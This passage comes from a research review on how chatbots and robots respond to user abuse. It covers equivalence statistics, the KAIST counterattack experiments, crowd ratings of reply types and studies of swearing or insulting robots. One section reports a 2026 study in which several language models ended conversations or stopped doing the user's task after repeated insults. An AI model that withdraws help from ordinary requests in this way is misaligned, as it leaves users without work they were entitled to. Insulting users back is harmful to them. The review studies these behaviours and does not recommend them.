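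To show that two agents are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test. They first decide on the largest difference that would be too small to matter, known as the equivalence margin. Suppose they choose 0.30 points. They then have to rule out two possibilities: that the counterattacking agent is at least 0.30 points more likable, and that it is at least 0.30 points less likable. The usual method tests each possibility separately:

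t₁ = (0.20 + 0.30) ÷ 0.15 = 3.33

t₂ = (0.20 − 0.30) ÷ 0.15 = −0.67

With 64 participants, t₁ must be above 1.67 and t₂ must be below −1.67 to show that the agents are equal. Only t₁ meets its threshold, so the experiment has ruled out a large advantage for the counterattacking agent but not a large disadvantage. It has not shown that the agents differ, either.

A quicker way to reach the same conclusion is to check the 90% confidence interval. The agents are equivalent if the whole interval lies between −0.30 and 0.30. In this example it runs from −0.05 to 0.45, so its upper end is too high. The next table adds three more invented results with the same standard deviation and margin.

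| Participants | Empathic agent's average lead | p-value for a difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.05 to 0.45 | Inconclusive |
| 64 | 0.60 | below 0.001 | 0.35 to 0.85 | Empathic agent clearly more likable |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.41 | −0.05 to 0.15 | Practically equal |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.25 | A real difference, but too small to matter |

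The first and third results both have p-values above 0.05, so they would look the same in a report that gave only p-values. But only the third supports the claim that counterattacking replies score as well as empathic ones.

The conclusion also depends on the margin. If the researchers in the first example had set the margin at 0.50 points, t₂ would have been −2.0 and the agents would have counted as equivalent. Half a point is a large margin on a five-point scale, and larger than many effects that chatbot researchers report. Researchers should therefore choose the margin before they see the data, and explain why a smaller difference would not matter to users.

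Experiments of the size used at KAIST would often fail to show that two equally likable agents are equivalent. Suppose that the two agents were exactly equally likable, with the same standard deviation of 1.2 and margin of 0.30. An experiment with 64 people would then show equivalence only about a quarter of the time, and one with 98 people a little under 60% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 140 people. These figures would change if real ratings varied more or less than the invented ones.

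An apparent tie on at least one quality becomes more likely when people rate several. If an empathic agent really were better on four scales, and an experiment had an 80% chance of detecting each difference, the chance of missing at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, assuming the results were independent. Ratings of the same agent tend to rise and fall together, so the true chance would probably be lower, but still considerable. A counterattacking agent that was consistently worse could therefore seem worse on some scales and equal on others. That may partly explain its conflicting results at KAIST, though a real advantage on some scales could produce the same pattern.

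### Abuse on request

The researchers assigned the KAIST participants a kind of abuse to use, so the participants were not insulting the agent spontaneously or in anger. This let the researchers compare replies to the same kinds of abuse, but it may have changed what the replies meant to the participants.

Li and colleagues criticise the 2020 experiment for relying on volunteers who were not anonymous and reported their own emotions. They point out that real users abuse agents voluntarily, anonymously and repeatedly. A laboratory volunteer may be reluctant to admit that an insult felt satisfying, or may report guilt because it seems the decent response.

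Someone who insults an agent on request may also be calm. The reply "You sound frustrated" would then be wrong, though it might suit a person whose alarm really did go off at the wrong time. The experiments could therefore underestimate how well empathy works on angry people. They could also overestimate it, because an angry user may find sympathy irritating when the problem remains, and hostile messages in the chatbot logs described earlier were more common after apologies than after other replies. Experiments with scripted abuse cannot show which effect is larger.

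A counterattack could also feel different to a volunteer than to a real customer. A volunteer may think it unfair to be insulted for following instructions, or may treat the exchange as a game and enjoy a sharp reply. A customer who is already furious about a failed booking is less likely to enjoy one.

Each participant also met all three agents (a within-subjects design), so some might have guessed that the researchers expected the kind agent to make them feel guilty, and answered accordingly.

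Three agents can appear in six orders. If everyone met the counterattacking agent last, the researchers could not tell whether it made people angry or people were tired of the experiment. Spreading participants evenly over the six orders would prevent this problem, but people could still compare the agents.

Researchers could study real anger by building mistakes into the chatbot, as Brendel and colleagues did with their tyre-change booking. When a user became abusive, the software could choose one of the three response styles at random, which would make the comparison fair among abusive users. The experiment would provide no evidence about users who stayed polite, and the researchers would have to recruit many people to get enough abusive users.

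### One laboratory in one country

The text, voice and facial-expression experiments all came from the same group at KAIST. Their agreement is stronger evidence about the effect of the group's own scripts than about empathic and hostile replies in general. If a counterattack was unusually clumsy, or an empathic line unusually good, a similar script in another medium would have the same problem. Other researchers would have to test replies they wrote themselves to find out whether the results generalize.

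The results may also depend on the country, as ratings of GPT-4o did in the ten-country study. If people in one country tend to give low ratings, the comparison would not change much, because all three agents would score lower. Different ideas about rudeness would matter more, because people shocked by an insult from a machine might rate a counterattack far below an empathic reply, while people used to joking insults might see little difference.

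Translation could also alter the result. Korean speakers show respect partly through verb endings, so an agent could insult someone just by choosing the wrong ending. English has no close equivalent. A researcher repeating a comparison in another language would have to check that the translated replies seemed as hostile or as kind as the originals, not just that the words matched.

### Do the results apply to current chatbots?

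The KAIST experiments predate current language models. A voice assistant in 2020 had a small set of replies to abuse, so avoidance, empathy and counterattack covered much of what a designer might have considered. A current model can object to the insult, sympathise and correct its mistake in one reply.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, tested how eight such models respond as a user becomes more abusive. The study comes close to a current version of the 2018 audit, but the researchers used a programming interface instead of the companies' own apps and did not study sexual harassment in particular. In July 2026 they ran 48 conversations with each model, half in English and half in Chinese. Each conversation began with a harmless request for help with coding, facts, planning or writing. Over the next four messages, the user moved from frustration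 to an insult, then personal abuse, then sustained abuse.

Three other language models judged whether each reply set a boundary, offered further help, did any of the task or withdrew from it. The researchers distinguished "hard disengagement", in which the model explicitly refuses to continue and offers no way to resume, from "soft withdrawal", in which it withdraws but leaves open the possibility of more help.

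Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro disengaged completely after the final abusive message in 24 of its 48 conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 15, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max in 13 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 10. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 never did. Gemini usually left with a short line such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", and it never commented on the user's tone.

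Some of the models that stayed stopped working on tasks. The next table shows how many of their 48 final replies contained any task work, such as code, editing or factual content.

| Model | Final replies with some work on a task |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 |

In all 48 final replies, both Claude models said they were still willing to help. Claude Fable 5 also responded to the user's tone in 47 of them, so it typically objected, stopped work and invited the user to continue later. This does not fit any of the three KAIST styles. It confronts the abuse, so it is not avoidance, and it is too calm to be a counterattack.

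In a large sample of the replies, the language models' labels matched those of human coders fairly well for complete disengagement (0.84, where 1 is a perfect match) but less well for soft withdrawal (0.64 to 0.68). The contrast between Gemini and Claude is therefore more trustworthy than the exact counts of soft withdrawals.

Guey and colleagues did not ask users to rate the replies, and their categories did not include empathy or hostility. Their results therefore cannot show which reply people like best, or how often current models sympathise or counterattack. The results do show that comparing three short scripts would miss much of what a current chatbot does when someone abuses it.

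None of the eight models disengaged completely in the first three exchanges, but they did so in four of 384 conversations at the fourth exchange and in 62 at the fifth. So an experiment in which each participant insults a chatbot once would probably never produce this response. Complete disengagement was rare, at one in 64, in conversations where the user was repeatedly frustrated but not insulting. The researchers caution that these conversations differed from the abusive ones in several ways, so the insults may not explain the whole difference.

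There appears to be no direct replication of the KAIST comparison with a language model, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. *Does it matter who is rude?* (Ludlage, 2026), a related bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, compares people's emotions after a polite or impolite conversation, and varies whether they think their partner is a chatbot or a human. This could help separate reactions to rudeness itself from reactions to a rude machine. But the experiment sets the chatbot's manner regardless of any abuse, so the thesis doesn't test retaliation.

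If a replication used a language model instead of scripted agents, the model might sometimes respond to an instruction to counterattack with a mild reprimand, or soften an insult with an apology. People might then rate the "counterattacking" agent well because it had hardly attacked them. Researchers could avoid this by generating the replies in advance and having other people confirm that they were hostile, but those replies would fit each conversation less closely.

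## Why might people rate a hostile reply well?

Humour is probably the best-supported reason, because people often laugh at machines that swear or insult them. Showing emotion can also make an agent seem more human, but an agent can do that without being hostile. The evidence that a hostile reply seems intelligent or fair is weak, and no study seems to have directly tested whether people value its unmistakable tone.

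Little of this evidence comes from agents that were answering abuse. An agent may swear at its own mistake ("Damn, wrong time") or in sympathy with the user ("You missed your flight? That's bloody awful"). People may enjoy this kind of swearing because it doesn't attack them, and still resent an insult. "Can't you get up without help?" is unprovoked rudeness if the user has only asked for an alarm. The KAIST researchers studied retaliation, in which the agent answers a user's insult with one of its own. People may judge an insult differently when they started the quarrel.

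The possible reasons for a good rating predict different patterns.

| Possible reason | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Emotion or self-respect | Higher human-likeness, but not necessarily higher likability or intelligence |
| Understanding of the insult | Higher intelligence, mainly when the reply refers to what the user said |
| Unmistakable tone | Higher tone clarity, and good ratings for any plain reply, kind or hostile |
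| Fairness | Higher appropriateness and likability, but only after an insult |
| Humour | Higher likability, mainly among people who find the reply funny |

### Emotion

The most detailed figures come from three experiments by Shippy and colleagues. They compared a robot that swore after making a mistake with one that said something mild, such as "Oops", and one that stayed silent. Students watched videos of the robots in the first experiment, and 98 other American adults watched them in the second. The table ranks the three versions, and its percentages show how much of the variation in ratings the robot's reaction explained, excluding stable differences between raters.

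| Rating | Students | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | Swearing and mild above silent (35%) | Swearing and mild above silent (30%) |
| Likability | Mild highest, then swearing, then silent (19%) | Mild highest, no significant difference between swearing and silent (28%) |
| Discomfort | Swearing highest (12%) | Swearing highest (30%) |
| Closeness to the robot | Swearing highest, then mild, then silent (28%) | Swearing and mild above silent (21%) |
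| Humour | Swearing highest, then mild, then silent (39%) | Swearing and mild above silent (33%) |

The swearing robot seemed more human than the silent one, but not significantly more human than the one that said "Oops". The 35% and 30% figures for human-likeness therefore mostly reflect whether the robot spoke. Any exclamation may be enough to suggest emotion.

Swearing also made the robot less likable. Among the students, much of this effect came from the religious curse mentioned earlier. Among the other adults, the swearing robot remained less likable than the mild one even without that curse.

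In the third experiment, 52 people on a university campus accepted a gift bag from a robot that had just bumped into a table. Fifteen of the 17 people who heard it swear called it relatable, compared with 11 of the 17 who heard "Oops" and three of the 18 who heard nothing. Nine people referred to the swearing robot with a pronoun other than "it", compared with three for the robot that said "Oops" and six for the silent one. With groups this small, the differences between the swearing robot and the one that said "Oops" could easily be due to chance. About a third of the people in both the swearing and silent groups described some discomfort.

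Disapproval can also make a chatbot seem human. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people to imagine they were about to do something unwise, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. A chatbot then advised against it directly, politely or with a "slip", in which it began to criticise the choice, hesitated and corrected itself. The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

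| Style | Anger | Surprise | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.62 |
| Polite | 1.73 | 1.87 | 3.44 |
| Slip | 2.39 | 2.52 | 3.00 |

Participants described the slips as funnier and more human-like than the other styles, and some found the polite chatbot boring. But the slips made them angrier than the polite advice did, and persuaded them less. The hesitations may also have made the chatbot seem more human, since "um" sounds human whether or not criticism follows. The criticism was mild and unprovoked, so people might be much angrier after a real insult.

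An agent can also use strong language to share the user's emotion. *I Know My AI Assistant Behaved Unethically* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019), a conference abstract, reports that people saw an AI assistant that swore along with them as more empathetic, especially when they were upset. The abstract gives no figures. It also reports that people judged the assistant's ethics by human moral standards, and that the results for human-likeness depended on gender. If the finding on swearing holds, it is a point in favour of empathy, because the assistant was taking the user's side, whereas a counterattacking reply uses similar words against the user.

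### Self-respect

An agent might also seem human because it stands up for itself. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) argues that refusing to comply and keeping to a boundary create an impression of self-determination. In its example, an AI is asked how it would resist someone who tried to make it say something it disagreed with, and it answers that it would politely state its belief and agree to disagree. This answer is polite, so an agent may be able to show self-respect without attacking anyone.

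People seem to associate difficult behaviour with having a will of one's own. In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) held a workshop where 17 people described current AI systems and then imagined their opposites. Participants called current systems passive and subservient, and their words for the opposites included "intrinsic motivation", "selfish" and "relatable". These associations came from a discussion, not from ratings of an agent that anyone had used.

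An experiment with a real robot gave this idea less support. Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, had 80 people play 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a small humanoid robot. On two occasions when the robot lost, it changed its hand gesture to win, swore, told the participant "you still suck at this game", or paused to stretch its hand, depending on the participant's group.

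Afterwards, people were significantly more likely to describe the cheating robot as having intentions or desires than they were the robot that stretched. Swearing and insults had no significant effect on these descriptions, though each group had only 20 people. Cheating makes sense only if the robot "wants" to win, whereas an insult could be a line that someone programmed it to say. A stock counterattack may therefore do little to make a chatbot seem to have a mind of its own.

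Researchers could separate the effects of expressing emotion and showing self-respect by testing four replies to the same insult. One would express hurt ("Ouch, that stings"), one would set a boundary ("I'll help when you stop calling me names"), one would do both and one would do neither. A second set could add an insult to each reply. If the replies without insults seemed as human as those with them, hostility itself would not be what makes an agent seem human.

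### Understanding the insult

A hostile reply could make an agent seem more intelligent than an avoidant reply would, because it suggests that the agent understood the insult. An agent that says "I don't know how to respond to that" may not have understood it. Hostility would have no such advantage over empathy, since "I'm sorry I made you miss your train" also shows understanding.

The rock-paper-scissors experiment is slight evidence of a link between insults and perceived intelligence. People rated the insulting robot as more knowledgeable than the one that stretched its hand (p = 0.049). Yasuda and colleagues suggest that by calling the participant bad at the game, the robot implied that it was the better player, which may have made it seem more intelligent. But this could be a chance finding, because the result was barely significant and participants rated several traits. The insult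 also wasn't a reply to anything the participant had said, so it didn't show that the robot understood language.

Becker, Ahrens and colleagues (2025), in *Robots with Attitudes*, found the reverse. Each of 66 people read a conversation in which a chatbot asked questions to guess a word someone had in mind. The chatbot guessed the word in both versions of the conversation, but in one it was friendly and in the other it made snarky comments and showed little interest in the game. On a scale where 0 was neutral and positive numbers meant agreement, readers rated the friendly chatbot's intelligence at 0.47 and the snarky one's at 0.25. They also thought the snarky chatbot had less empathy (−0.22 compared with 0.33).

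The snarky chatbot may have seemed less intelligent because it was uncooperative as well as rude. Each version appeared in only one conversation, so a better-written snarky chatbot might have seemed more intelligent. Still, rudeness evidently does not make an agent seem clever by default.

A fairer test would vary hostility and understanding separately. Suppose a user writes, "You useless idiot, I missed my train." The table shows four replies that researchers could compare.

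| | Refers to the complaint | Could follow any insult |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | "You typed 7 p.m., so you made yourself miss it." | "No, you're the idiot." |
| Kind | "I'm sorry you missed your train." | "I'm sorry you're upset." |

If people value understanding, they should find both agents in the left-hand column more intelligent. If they associate aggression with intelligence, they should prefer both agents in the top row. The first hostile reply also blames the user for the mistake, so the kind version would need a similar correction ("The alarm was set for 7 p.m., but I'm sorry you missed your train").

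### An unmistakable tone

A hostile reply makes the chatbot's attitude clear, while a polite one can seem insincere. Participants in Cai and colleagues' workshop compared the tone of current AI to that of customer service and human resources departments, and imagined the opposite as "frank". Cox and colleagues cite a study by Rea and others in which people found a polite exercise robot friendly but sometimes disingenuous. An impolite version made people feel more competitive and exercise harder.

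People may therefore give a rude agent some credit for honesty. But the exercise study found an effect on effort and doesn't show that people liked the robot's clarity. An impolite coach is also a familiar character, and people may accept harsh words during a workout but not from a customer-service chatbot.

Sarcastic replies could help researchers separate the appeal of clarity from that of humour. "Brilliant, blame the alarm clock" is less clear than "You're an idiot" but probably funnier, so people should rate it higher if they value humour and lower if they value a clear tone. Researchers would also need to test a plainly kind reply, because people who simply want a clear tone should like it at least as much as a plain insult.

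### Fairness

People often excuse someone who retaliates after long provocation. If they excused chatbots in the same way, they would rate a hostile reply better when the user had been abusive first.

*The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) tested whether people excuse a robot for fighting back as readily as they excuse a human. The 127 participants watched 14 clips of people mistreating either a man or a robot, for example by kicking the victim or shouting "You are completely useless!" In two further clips the victim fought back, first by throwing away a bully's hockey stick and then by hitting and kicking. The robot was a computer-generated figure that copied the man's movements, so both victims behaved identically.

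Participants rated each clip on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (required), where 3 meant "frowned upon". They judged mistreatment of the man and the robot about equally unacceptable (2.40 and 2.53), but they rated fighting back at 3.74 for the man and 2.99 for the robot. The same blows looked more abusive when the robot delivered them, and a statistical analysis linked this difference to the gap in ratings for fighting back.

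Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people think robots deserve protection from harm but have no equal right to defend themselves. People may also expect robots to be more rational than humans, or find a violent robot threatening. The last reason would apply much less to a chatbot, which can't physically attack anyone. The participants were also onlookers who had neither abused the robot nor been attacked by it.

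The experiment suggests that provocation excuses a machine less than a person, but it may still excuse a machine somewhat. To measure how much, researchers would have to show participants the same retort after an insult and after a polite complaint. If people judge the retort by its fairness, they should rate it much better after the insult. They might do the same if they judge it by its humour, because a comeback is often funnier when the other person deserves it. Researchers should therefore ask participants to rate both how deserved and how funny the retort was.

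### Humour

People were significantly more likely to look amused when the rock-paper-scissors robot swore at its loss or insulted the winner than when it cheated. In the campus experiment, 76% of people laughed when the robot swore, 71% when it said "Oops" and 17% when it stayed silent. Most of the comedy there may have come from the robot reacting to its own clumsiness, whether or not it swore.

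The students who watched the videos found the swearing robot funniest and felt closest to it, but they liked the mild one more. Some people probably enjoyed the joke while others took offence. One student thought the profanity made the robot more lifelike, and another thought it sounded aggressive and less kind. Humour could therefore split opinion in a way that an average rating hides.

Insults may be easier to laugh at when they come from a machine. Ludlage tested a related idea in the Leiden bachelor's thesis. 104 participants chatted for four minutes with a language model that was either polite or dismissive and argumentative. Some were told they were talking to a chatbot, and others that they were talking to a human. The table gives their average anger afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 5.

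| Supposed partner | Polite | Impolite |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1.49 | 2.64 |
| Human | 1.58 | 3.65 |

Rudeness made people angrier whether they thought they were talking to a chatbot or a human, but the increase was smaller with a chatbot. In their written answers, some people called the rude chatbot funny or sassy, while others called it mean or judgmental. People who thought the rude partner was human mostly reported irritation. ChatGPT summarised these answers for the thesis, and its summary is less reliable evidence than a count by human readers would be.

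The difference in anger is also uncertain. Anger was one of 12 emotions in the questionnaire, and a joint test of all 12 found no significant effect of the human or chatbot label. The label also did not significantly change how rudeness affected people's overall negative feelings. The thesis did not measure likability or human-likeness, and the rudeness was unprovoked.

This result is compatible with the harsher judgement of the robot that fought back. A person may think a machine shouldn't attack people and still feel less hurt by its insults, because they don't believe the machine means what it says.

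Sarcastic agents can be popular, but it is hard to tell how much of their appeal comes from the sarcasm. *Dobby* (2023) describes a slightly sarcastic robot tour guide based on GPT-4. People rated its level of personality at 5.88 on average, compared with 2.09 for a version that could not converse, and one visitor called it "sassy". Most of this gap might be due to the ability to converse, so a friendly version that could also talk would have been a better comparison.

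Becker and colleagues made such a comparison in a second experiment, in which 63 people drew pictures for a humanoid robot to guess. When it guessed wrong, the friendly robot frowned and shook its head, while the disagreeable one put its hand to its face and looked angry. People liked the friendly robot significantly more. Humour evidently does not always make up for an agent's rudeness, especially when someone is trying to complete a task with it.

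People may rate a hostile reply better if they have asked for the rudeness. Cai and colleagues use "antagonistic AI" for systems that deliberately oppose, criticise or insult the user. They distinguish systems that compete with users, systems that argue against their ideas and systems that attack them personally. The researchers tried "Debbie Downer", a chatbot that harshly criticises any idea, and found its antagonism easier to take when it was funny. One of them kept using it for brainstorming.

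The researchers offer this as a starting point for discussion, not as evidence that antagonism works. They also think the benefits of antagonism may depend on users choosing it and being able to stop it. A person who swears at a chatbot over a missed train has not agreed to be the target of jokes, and a hostile reply attacks them personally rather than criticizing an idea.

To test directly whether humour explains the good ratings, researchers could have a separate group of people rate many replies for how funny and how hostile they are, then use those scores to choose a witty insult, an unfunny insult, a harmless joke and a plain reply to compare. If humour is the explanation, the harmless joke should be rated about as well as the witty insult, and the unfunny insult should be rated poorly.

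The experiment should also last long enough for a hostile reply to stop being funny. In the rock-paper-scissors game, the robot repeated its curse or insult word for word, and people reacted less strongly the second time. Yasuda and colleagues suggest that the exact repetition may have made it seem more robotic. A language model could vary its retorts, but a user who abuses it every day might still tire of them.

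## Which replies do onlookers and outside raters approve of?

Onlookers mostly approve of replies that refuse the abuse without returning it. In the largest study, raters found a polite refusal the most appropriate reply to sexual harassment and an insult the least appropriate. But onlookers who belong to the group under attack sometimes rate a counterattack higher than a flat refusal. Many onlookers also disapprove of apologetic sympathy, although abusers seem to respond well to it.

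### The 2019 crowd evaluation

The year after their audit of voice assistants, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) collected a larger set of replies for *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*. They condensed the abusive messages in 600,000 conversations with American customers into 109 prompts and sent these to 17 systems: the four commercial assistants, four rule-based chatbots, four data-driven chatbots and five adult chatbots. The systems gave 2,441 replies of 14 types. Crowdworkers rated all types except ungrammatical and incoherent replies.

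Each rater saw a prompt with four randomly chosen replies and scored each reply against a reference, on a scale the rater chose. The researchers rescaled all scores to between 0 and 1. They defined "appropriate" as acceptable behaviour at work and told raters that one speaker was a machine. They recruited 472 people and kept 18,826 scores, or about eight per reply.

| Type of reply | What the agent does | Average score |
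|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | Declines to answer | 0.480 |
| No answer | Stays silent | 0.445 |
| Joke | Is funny without encouraging more harassment | 0.429 |
| "I don't know" | Says it doesn't know or understand | 0.429 |
| Reprimand | Tells the user off | 0.423 |
| Deflection | Changes the subject on purpose | 0.414 |
| Playing along | Answers as if the question were ordinary | 0.408 |
| Humorous refusal | Declines with a joke | 0.406 |
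| Indirect answer | Avoids the question | 0.401 |
| Search results | Searches the web or offers to | 0.391 |
| Flirtation | Responds suggestively | 0.344 |
| Retaliation | Insults the user back | 0.341 |

Most of the differences in the middle of the table were not statistically significant, so the exact order there means little. Polite refusal scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than retaliation, a sizeable gap, but only about 0.2 higher than silence.

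Polite refusal ranked first among men, women and every age group. The workplace definition probably helped, since an employee who calmly declines an obscene question does what most employers would want. Refusals also suit more situations, because an agent can decline a question, a comment or a demand in nearly the same words, whereas a direct answer makes sense only after a question.

The low scores for flirtation and retaliation warrant more caution. To weed out careless raters, Cercas Curry and Rieser removed anyone who gave high ratings to the adult chatbots' replies more than 55% of the time, which would also have removed people who sincerely liked such replies. The retaliation was also often crude. Retaliation made up 58% of the replies from Captain Howdy, an adult chatbot, and the paper's example of the category contains a homophobic slur. The study is therefore good evidence that people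 object to slurs, but weaker evidence that they would object to a mild comeback.

Alley, a chatbot for language learners, was rated best. It refused politely in 31% of its replies, compared with 2% (Alexa) to 17% (Cortana) for the commercial assistants. Their average scores, between 0.418 and 0.431, were not significantly better than the 0.405 scored by Eliza, the program from the 1960s.

### How age and the kind of abuse changed the order

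The researchers had usable demographic information for 190 raters. The next table shows how four of the 12 types scored in each age group.

| Type of reply | 18–24 | 25–34 | 35–44 | 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.479 | 0.478 | 0.509 | 0.485 |
| "I don't know" | 0.409 | 0.441 | 0.461 | 0.463 |
| Joke | 0.427 | 0.445 | 0.438 | 0.308 |
| Retaliation | 0.355 | 0.312 | 0.369 | 0.364 |

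The youngest raters scored "I don't know" and indirect answers lower than the other raters did. Raters aged 45 and over rated jokes lowest, below even retaliation. They may have felt that a joke, unlike retaliation, makes light of harassment. The researchers compared many groups and reply types without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some smaller differences may be due to chance. The older raters' dislike of jokes is more convincing because the gap is large.

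The kind of harassment mattered as well.

| Type of reply | Question about gender or sexuality | Sexual comment | Sexual insult | Sexual demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.478 | 0.493 | 0.491 | 0.465 |
| Indirect answer | 0.376 | 0.414 | 0.417 | 0.483 |
| Reprimand | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.453 | 0.434 |
| Joke | 0.440 | 0.396 | No examples | 0.432 |
| Retaliation | 0.345 | 0.393 | 0.327 | 0.333 |

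Reprimands scored better after insults and demands than after questions and comments, which suggests that people want the firmness of a reply to match the offence. Research on robots that refuse improper commands suggests the same. *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance* (Jackson, Williams and Smith, 2020) cites earlier studies which found that a refusal too harsh for the offence can seem inappropriate and make the robot less likable.

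Retaliation did not follow this pattern. It scored lowest after an insult, when provocation should have excused it most. The comparison is imperfect because the agents' own insults varied from prompt to prompt, but it does not support the idea that onlookers find retaliation fair.

### Men, women and assertive replies

Men and women did not differ significantly in the crowd evaluation, but a much smaller study suggests they may differ when the choices include replies that name the harassment. In *How should Conversational Agent systems respond to sexual harassment?* (De Grazia, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues, 2024), 11 women and 11 men chose among replies to four prompts. Half of the replies came from commercial assistants, and the researchers wrote the others.

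When the user asked the agent to take off its clothes, nine of the women but only five of the men chose a reply that called the behaviour unacceptable and described it as sexual harassment. Men tended to choose neutral replies such as "I'm digital." With so few people, this gap could easily be due to chance.

The same evaluators then heard the most popular replies in a friendly, an angry and an assertive synthetic voice. The assertive voice was meant to sound direct and serious but not angry. For every reply, at least eight of the 11 evaluators of each gender preferred the assertive voice, and no more than two preferred the angry one. De Grazia and colleagues conclude that agents should be more assertive. This is compatible with the crowd evaluation, where the winning reply also set a limit without attacking anyone.

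### Onlookers whom the abuse also targets

Onlookers may have a stake in the reply when the abuse targets a group as well as an agent. In *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour* (Winkle, Melsión and colleagues, 2021), 311 Swedish pupils aged 10 to 15 watched a video of Sara, a robot with a female face and voice. Sara encourages two young people to study robotics, saying that it would especially like to work with girls and that the future is too important to leave to men. The boy in the video calls this stupid or, in the version for older pupils, calls the robot an idiot and says that girls belong in the kitchen.

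Sara then gave one of three replies: it refused to respond, argued that mixed teams of men and women make better robots, or insulted the boy and said it wouldn't want to work with him anyway. Girls rated the arguing robot the most credible, the insulting one next and the refusing one least. The credibility ratings covered expertise, trustworthiness and goodwill, including whether the robot would stand up for them. Boys' ratings did not differ significantly between the replies.

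The flat refusal, "I won't respond to that", is close to the kind of reply that crowdworkers rated highest. But the crowdworkers were judging workplace manners. The girls had just heard someone disparage girls, so to them a robot that declined to respond had also failed to defend them.

Girls who saw the counterattack respected the robot more but became less interested in learning about robotics, with their average interest falling from 2.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 4. Winkle and colleagues suggest that some girls saw the robot as an authority and imagined it berating them too. Yet the counterattack was the only reply after which girls agreed more strongly that it is important to encourage girls to study computer science.

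In *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, Winkle, Jackson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 225 adults at universities in the United States, Sweden and Japan. The reasoned argument again made the robot more credible than the refusal did, this time among both men and women. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the insult was better or worse than either of the other replies.

Participants also chose how the robot should respond in general. The options were avoidance, a counterattack and two kinds of empathy, one of which included an apology for causing frustration. The table gives the approximate share who chose each kind of empathy.

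| Participants | Empathy without an apology | Empathy with an apology |
|---|---|---|
| American women | 82% | 0% |
| American men | 63% | 8% |
| Swedish women | 70% | 0% |
| Swedish men | 55% | 10% |
| Japanese women | 57% | 24% |
| Japanese men | 43% | 29% |

Counterattacking was the second most popular choice in the United States and Sweden but the least popular in Japan, where 7% of women and 9% of men chose it. Seven of the 12 Swedish women who had just watched the robot insult the boy chose counterattacking, so seeing a counterattack may make it more acceptable to some people.

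These votes may overstate support for real hostility. The questionnaire defined counterattacking as trying to defeat or get even with the user, but one of its two examples was the mild "Well, that's not going to get us anywhere." The list also left out the reasoned argument, which had done best in the videos.

### Sympathy for the agent

Onlookers can feel sorry for a device that does nothing to invite sympathy. In *‘Alexa, I feel for you!’ Observers’ Empathetic Reactions towards a Conversational Agent* (2021), Carolus, Wienrich and colleagues showed 140 people a five-minute video of a man giving instructions to an Amazon Echo while he cooked. Depending on the version, when the Echo failed to carry out his instructions, he either calmly corrected himself or called it names, yelled and finally shoved it away. The versions also varied in whether he addressed it as "Alexa" or "Computer".

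People who saw the rude version reported more pity and empathy for the device and a stronger belief that it had feelings. After allowing for the other factors in the analysis, rudeness accounted for about 17% of the variation in pity, but only 7% in empathy and 3% in the belief that the device had feelings. Many viewers apparently pitied the Echo without becoming much more convinced that it could suffer. Neither the name nor the viewer's gender or experience with voice assistants made a significant difference.

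Onlookers may pity an abused device without thinking better of it. In a pretest with 89 other people, the rude man made a much worse impression than the calm one, but ratings of the device did not differ significantly. In another online experiment, 195 people watched a user either forgive Alexa for a misunderstanding or abuse it, while the device's light expressed joy, anger, sorrow or no particular emotion. Participants viewed Alexa more negatively when the user was abusive, possibly because the outburst drew attention to the mistake that caused it.

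The light could also make onlookers empathise with Alexa, especially when it expressed a negative emotion that suited the situation. Designers could therefore use a light to show that abuse is unwelcome without making the agent apologise or insult anyone. But onlookers who empathise with Alexa when its light expresses anger may not approve of angry words, which, unlike a light, can hurt the user.

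An agent that withdraws may upset onlookers more than one that protests. In one experiment, people saw someone mistreat a small robot, and most stepped in to help. Participants perceived more verbal mistreatment and felt more distress when the robot briefly shut down afterwards than when it reacted emotionally or ignored the abuse. Watching a chatbot end a conversation might have a similar effect, although a chat window closing is less dramatic than a robot shutting down.

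### What people say in the agent's place

Researchers can also ask people to supply the reply themselves. In *Neutral by Default?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 25 women and 25 men play a voice agent. Each heard three short recordings of a distressed speaker and had up to 20 seconds to answer aloud. The speaker was angry about a betrayal by a friend or relative, sad about children suffering from illness or war, or frightened after finding a body in the woods.

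Software labelled the emotion in each spoken answer. Most of the men's answers sounded neutral in all three situations. The women's answers varied more, and many sounded sad or happy, which the researchers interpret as sharing the speaker's feelings or offering encouragement. People seldom sounded angry when responding to anger.

Ma and colleagues recommend a neutral first reply as a safe default. Their evidence is indirect, because nobody rated the replies, and people may reply neutrally because they feel awkward talking to a recording. The labels also reflect tone of voice more than words, so the software might label "I'm so sorry that happened to you" as neutral if someone says it flatly. The researchers add that women more often expressed explicit empathy and reassurance, but report no count of such phrases.

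None of the speakers was abusing the agent. The angry one was angry at somebody else, so it was easy for participants to be kind. They might have been less restrained if the speaker had insulted them.

### Why approval and liking can diverge

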